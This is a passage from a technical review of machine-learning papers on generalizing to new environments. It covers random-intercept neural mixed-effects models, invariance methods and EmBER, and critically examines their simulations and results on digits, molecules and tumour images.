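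If a small loss is tolerated, there may also be no minimal encoder. With the unequal weights, merging (1, 1) with (1, 0) loses 0.0036 bits, and merging (0, 1) with (0, 0) loses the same amount. If ε is 0.005 bits, either merge is acceptable alone, but making both loses 0.007 bits, which is too much. A minimal encoder would have to make both merges, so none exists. If ε is 0.01 bits, the encoder that keeps only c₁ is acceptable and minimal, and the minimal encoder is invariant again.

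### When the environment affects the target

If hospitals use different diagnostic criteria, the target depends on the environment as well as on the causal features. This violates the model behind Proposition 8 and Patel's modularity assumption, and in general no encoder of the image is then invariant.

Slavutsky and Blei describe the resulting trade-off by expanding I(Y;X,E | Z) with the chain rule in both possible orders, which gives

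I(X;Y | Z) = I(Y;E | Z) + I(X;Y | E, Z) − I(Y;E | X).

The last term is the irreducible risk, which is the same for every encoder. Moving it to the left side shows that, with the best predictor for Z, the environment-average risk is the sum of two quantities. I(Y;E | Z) is the instability of the representation, and I(X;Y | E, Z) is the information it loses within environments. For the two coins, in bits:

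| Weights | Encoder keeps | Instability | Loss within environments | Environment-average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | c₁ | 0 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| Equal | All of x | 0.030 | 0 | 0.030 |
| Equal | Nothing | 0 | 0.308 | 0.308 |
| 3 to 1 | c₁ | 0 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| 3 to 1 | All of x | 0.022 | 0 | 0.022 |

With equal weights, discarding the unreliable digit removes instability but adds an equal loss within environments. With unequal weights, keeping the digit gives a lower average risk, even though it makes the encoder less stable.

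Slavutsky and Blei use the identity to compare their encoder with one chosen only to minimise I(Y;E | Z). The comparison is a little unfair to practical invariance methods, which also optimise for prediction.

### Random intercepts

The paper's alternative to invariance is a *random-intercept model*. For a binary target, the log-odds that Y = 1 in environment e are u(x) + γₑ. The score u(x) is a weighted sum of the encoder's outputs and is the same function in every environment. Each environment has its own intercept γₑ, a single number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. A hospital that diagnoses pneumonia unusually readily would have a positive intercept.

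Statisticians have used such models for grouped data since the 1960s, usually with linear scores. *Neural Generalized Mixed-Effects Models* (Slavutsky, Salazar and Blei, 2026) replaces the linear part with neural networks. Fitting the model requires calculating the probability of all the labels in an environment for a given intercept, then averaging over possible intercepts. For binary targets, this average has no simple formula.

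They turn it into a differential equation. If L(ξ) is the logarithm of the quantity to integrate and H(ξ) is the logarithm of the integral up to ξ, then

dH/dξ = exp(L(ξ) − H(ξ)).

A numerical solver computes H across the range of intercepts, and the training program can differentiate through each solver step to adjust the network. Cutting off the range at M standard deviations causes an error that shrinks at least as fast as exp(−M²/2)/M as M grows. For large datasets, training uses only some of each group's observations at a time, which is faster but biases the updates.

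The intercept is unknown for a new environment, so the model averages over it. If u(x) = 2, the probability would be 0.88 at a hospital with an intercept of 0, but averaging over hospitals with σ = 2 lowers it to 0.78. Averaging always moves the probability towards 0.5 but never past it, so the more likely class in a new environment depends only on u(x). The intercept therefore improves probability forecasts directly, but it can improve accuracy only by changing what the network learns during training.

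In one experiment, networks classified microscope images of cells as untreated or as having one gene silenced. The images were grouped by imaging site. At new sites, the random-intercept network had a lower log loss and higher accuracy than networks that received the site as an input. At sites from the training data, those networks were more accurate than the random-intercept network but had a higher log loss.

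A single intercept can only shift every forecast at a hospital up or down, so it can't describe a feature whose effect reverses between hospitals, like the metal mark in the example of the two invented hospitals.

### The simulation

Slavutsky and Blei compared the random-intercept model with ordinary training and several invariance methods, using the same network design for every method within each experiment. The invariance methods included invariant risk minimisation, *VaREx*, which penalises differences in loss between environments, and, for binary targets, *CLoVE*, which penalises poor calibration in each environment. They chose the penalty strengths by grid search.

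The first experiment used artificial data with a known best answer. Each environment has a number e. The causal feature c is e plus noise, the spurious feature is αe plus noise, and the target is

y = c + αe + noise.

The parameter α controls the direct effect of the environment. There were 50 training and 50 test environments, each with 1,000 cases, and the networks had two hidden layers of 32 units. The lowest possible environment-average risk is

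½ log(1 + α²V/σ_ε²), where 1/V = 1/σₑ² + 1/σ_c² + α²/σᵤ².

V is the variance of e given both features, and the σ² terms are the variances of the target noise, e, and the noise in the two features. If α and all the σ² terms are 1, the minimum is 0.21 bits. The random-intercept model nearly matched the minimum for every α, while the other methods got further from it as α grew.

The near-perfect match is surprising because the standard random-intercept model treats the intercept as independent of the input, and here both features are correlated with e. Within an environment, y rises by 1 for each unit of c and does not depend on the spurious feature, s. A model fitted to 1,000 cases per environment should learn this relation and forecast y = c in a new environment. With all variances equal to 1, its risk would be 0.5 bits. The best forecast is c + (c + s)/3, because both features help to estimate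 e.

The reported model apparently learned something close to this pooled relation, possibly because it was trained in batches of 100 cases, which may have included only a few from each environment. Ordinary training is also meant to learn the pooled relation, so its poor result probably comes from how the networks were fitted, including how they estimated the spread of y.

In a harder version, the environment also changed the effect of c, which a random intercept cannot represent. The random-intercept model still had the lowest risk of the trained models, but it came close to the minimum only when α was above 0.5, where most of the environment's effect was a simple shift.

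### Coloured digits with a direct effect

For the next experiment, Slavutsky and Blei changed the coloured digits so that the label depends on whether the digit is even or odd. Even digits have one of the two colours five eighths of the time and odd digits three eighths. In one version the label depends only on parity. In the other it also depends on colour, and the environment sets the size of the effect, r:

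| Digit | P(Y = 1), first colour | P(Y = 1), second colour |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.75 + r | 0.75 − r |
| Odd | 0.25 + r | 0.25 − r |

In training, r was 0.10, 0.15 or 0.20. The test environments included r = 0.15, r = 0 and the negatives of all three training values. The random-intercept model came closest to the best possible accuracy in every test environment of both versions.

Slavutsky and Blei conclude that their model retains useful information about colour when colour affects the label. Accuracy can't show this, because in all these environments label 1 is more likely for every even digit and label 0 for every odd one. A classifier that ignores colour can therefore reach the best possible accuracy, 0.75 + r/4. Since all methods trained for a single pass through the data, the differences in accuracy may mostly reflect how well each network had learned to tell odd digits from even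 ones.

Log loss would be more informative. At r = 0.15, a forecaster that uses the correct probabilities for both parity and colour has a log loss of 0.66 bits, compared with 0.75 for one that uses parity alone. If r then changes to −0.15 and neither forecaster adapts, the first one's loss rises to 1.19 bits and the second one's to 0.89. Keeping colour helps in familiar environments, but after a reversal it gives worse forecasts than always answering 50 percent. An average over the training environments does not show this, because none of them has a negative r.

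### Molecules

The third experiment used OGB-MolPCBA, a collection of molecules with results from laboratory screening tests, called assays. The task was to predict whether a molecule is active in an assay. Each environment consisted of molecules with the same core structure. Slavutsky and Blei chose the four assays with at least 1,000 training examples and at least 5 percent active molecules. They trained a graph network with two message-passing layers of width 32 for ten passes through the data. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the variation between runs.

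| Assay | Ordinary training | Best invariance method | Random intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 588342 | 81.0 ± 18.8 | 88.4 ± 3.1 | 90.8 ± 0.7 |
| 686979 | 79.0 ± 3.6 | 73.2 ± 9.2 | 82.8 ± 0.0 |
| 504332 | 64.9 ± 25.2 | 72.8 ± 21.9 | 86.6 ± 0.0 |
| 686978 | 65.4 ± 20.4 | 72.7 ± 3.0 | 77.1 ± 0.2 |

The random-intercept model also had the best log loss and calibration on all four assays. But most molecules are inactive, so high accuracy is easy to get. The counts in *Massively Multitask Networks for Drug Discovery* (2015) imply that always answering "inactive" would be right for 93.1 percent of the compounds screened in assay 588342, 91.2 percent in 504332 and 84.9 percent in 686978. The random-intercept model was less accurate than this on all three, although the proportions in its test sets may differ.

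The model's accuracy on two assays is also suspiciously constant across training runs. Separately trained networks rarely match to a tenth of a percentage point unless they make the same prediction for nearly every molecule. If the model called every test molecule inactive, its accuracy implies that 17.2 percent of the test molecules were active in assay 686979 and 13.4 percent in 504332. Predicting those percentages for every molecule would give log losses of 0.459 and 0.394 nats, lower than the model's 0.508 and 0.425. The results therefore show that the random-intercept model was more stable than the alternatives, but not that it learned which molecules are active.

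### Tumours at new hospitals

Camelyon17 is a collection of small images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, and the task is to detect tumours. Its standard version, described in *WILDS* (2020), has 302,436 training images from three hospitals, taken from only 30 slides. Slavutsky and Blei report that, on the held-out hospitals, their model had the highest accuracy and lowest log loss of the methods they tested.

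The experiments used a small network with two convolutional layers. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021) gives the usual choice as DenseNet-121, which has 121 layers. A larger network still has difficulty with new hospitals. In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), a DenseNet-121 reached 96.6 percent accuracy on new images from the training hospitals, but only 78.7 and 67.3 percent at the two held-out hospitals. In *WILDS*, invariant risk minimisation reached 64.2 percent at the test hospital, with a standard deviation of 8.1 points. Because results vary this much, a ranking of methods with one small network may not hold for larger ones.

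This dataset is also an uncertain test of a direct environment effect. *WILDS* notes that the hospitals differ mainly in how they stain the tissue, and that specialised training with altered stains can close the accuracy gap on a variant of the dataset. Staining changes the image without changing whether a tumour is present, so an invariant encoder may exist. Slavutsky and Blei say they don't know whether the hospitals also differ in how they label tumours. Three training hospitals also provide little information about how much intercepts vary across a population of hospitals.

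### Letting the input suggest its environment

A random intercept has the same distribution for every input, but an input can be evidence about the environment it came from. Slavutsky, Shen and colleagues (2026) use this evidence in *Environment-Robust Representation Learning with Empirical Bayes*. They assume that environments change only how common certain hidden states are, not how those states relate to the input and the target.

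Suppose a hidden disease is present in 10 percent of patients at one clinic and 90 percent at another, and a test result is three times as likely with the disease as without it. After this result, the probability of disease is 0.25 at the first clinic and 0.96 at the second. Now suppose we don't know which clinic a patient came from, and both were equally likely before the test. Because the result is more common at the second clinic, the probabilities of the two clinics become 0.3 and 0.7. Weighting by these gives the correct probability of disease, 0.75, whereas the plain average is 0.61.

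Their method, *EmBER*, learns these weights with a separate network and uses them to average the forecasts for the training environments. It compresses each input to a single hidden number, which is enough for a binary target because the pooled forecast is also a single number. The table shows accuracy in percent, except for sepsis, where it shows the probability of ranking a patient who develops sepsis above one who does not.

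| Task | Ordinary training | Invariant risk minimisation | EmBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits with four hidden types | 65.0 | 74.7 | 78.7 |
| Telling quasars from stars | 89.7 | 89.1 | 92.1 |
| Detecting bowel cancer from gut bacteria | 58.7 | 58.8 | 59.1 |
| Predicting sepsis in intensive care | 0.692 | 0.724 | 0.740 |

EmBER's advantage over invariant risk minimisation was not statistically significant for the digits or for sepsis. On bowel cancer, EmBER roughly halved the log loss of ordinary training, from 1.685 to 0.850 nats, but this is still worse than the 0.693 nats from forecasting 50 percent for every patient.

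The clearest result came from a simulation that matched the method's assumptions. EmBER reached 92.8 percent accuracy, close to the best possible 93.4, while ordinary training reached 57.7. The learned weights seem essential, since replacing them with equal weights at test time lowered accuracy from 93.5 to 61.4 percent in a variant of this simulation. With 36 training environments, the other methods improved substantially and EmBER's advantage became much smaller. This is expected if ordinary training has the same target and is limited mainly by having too few environments.
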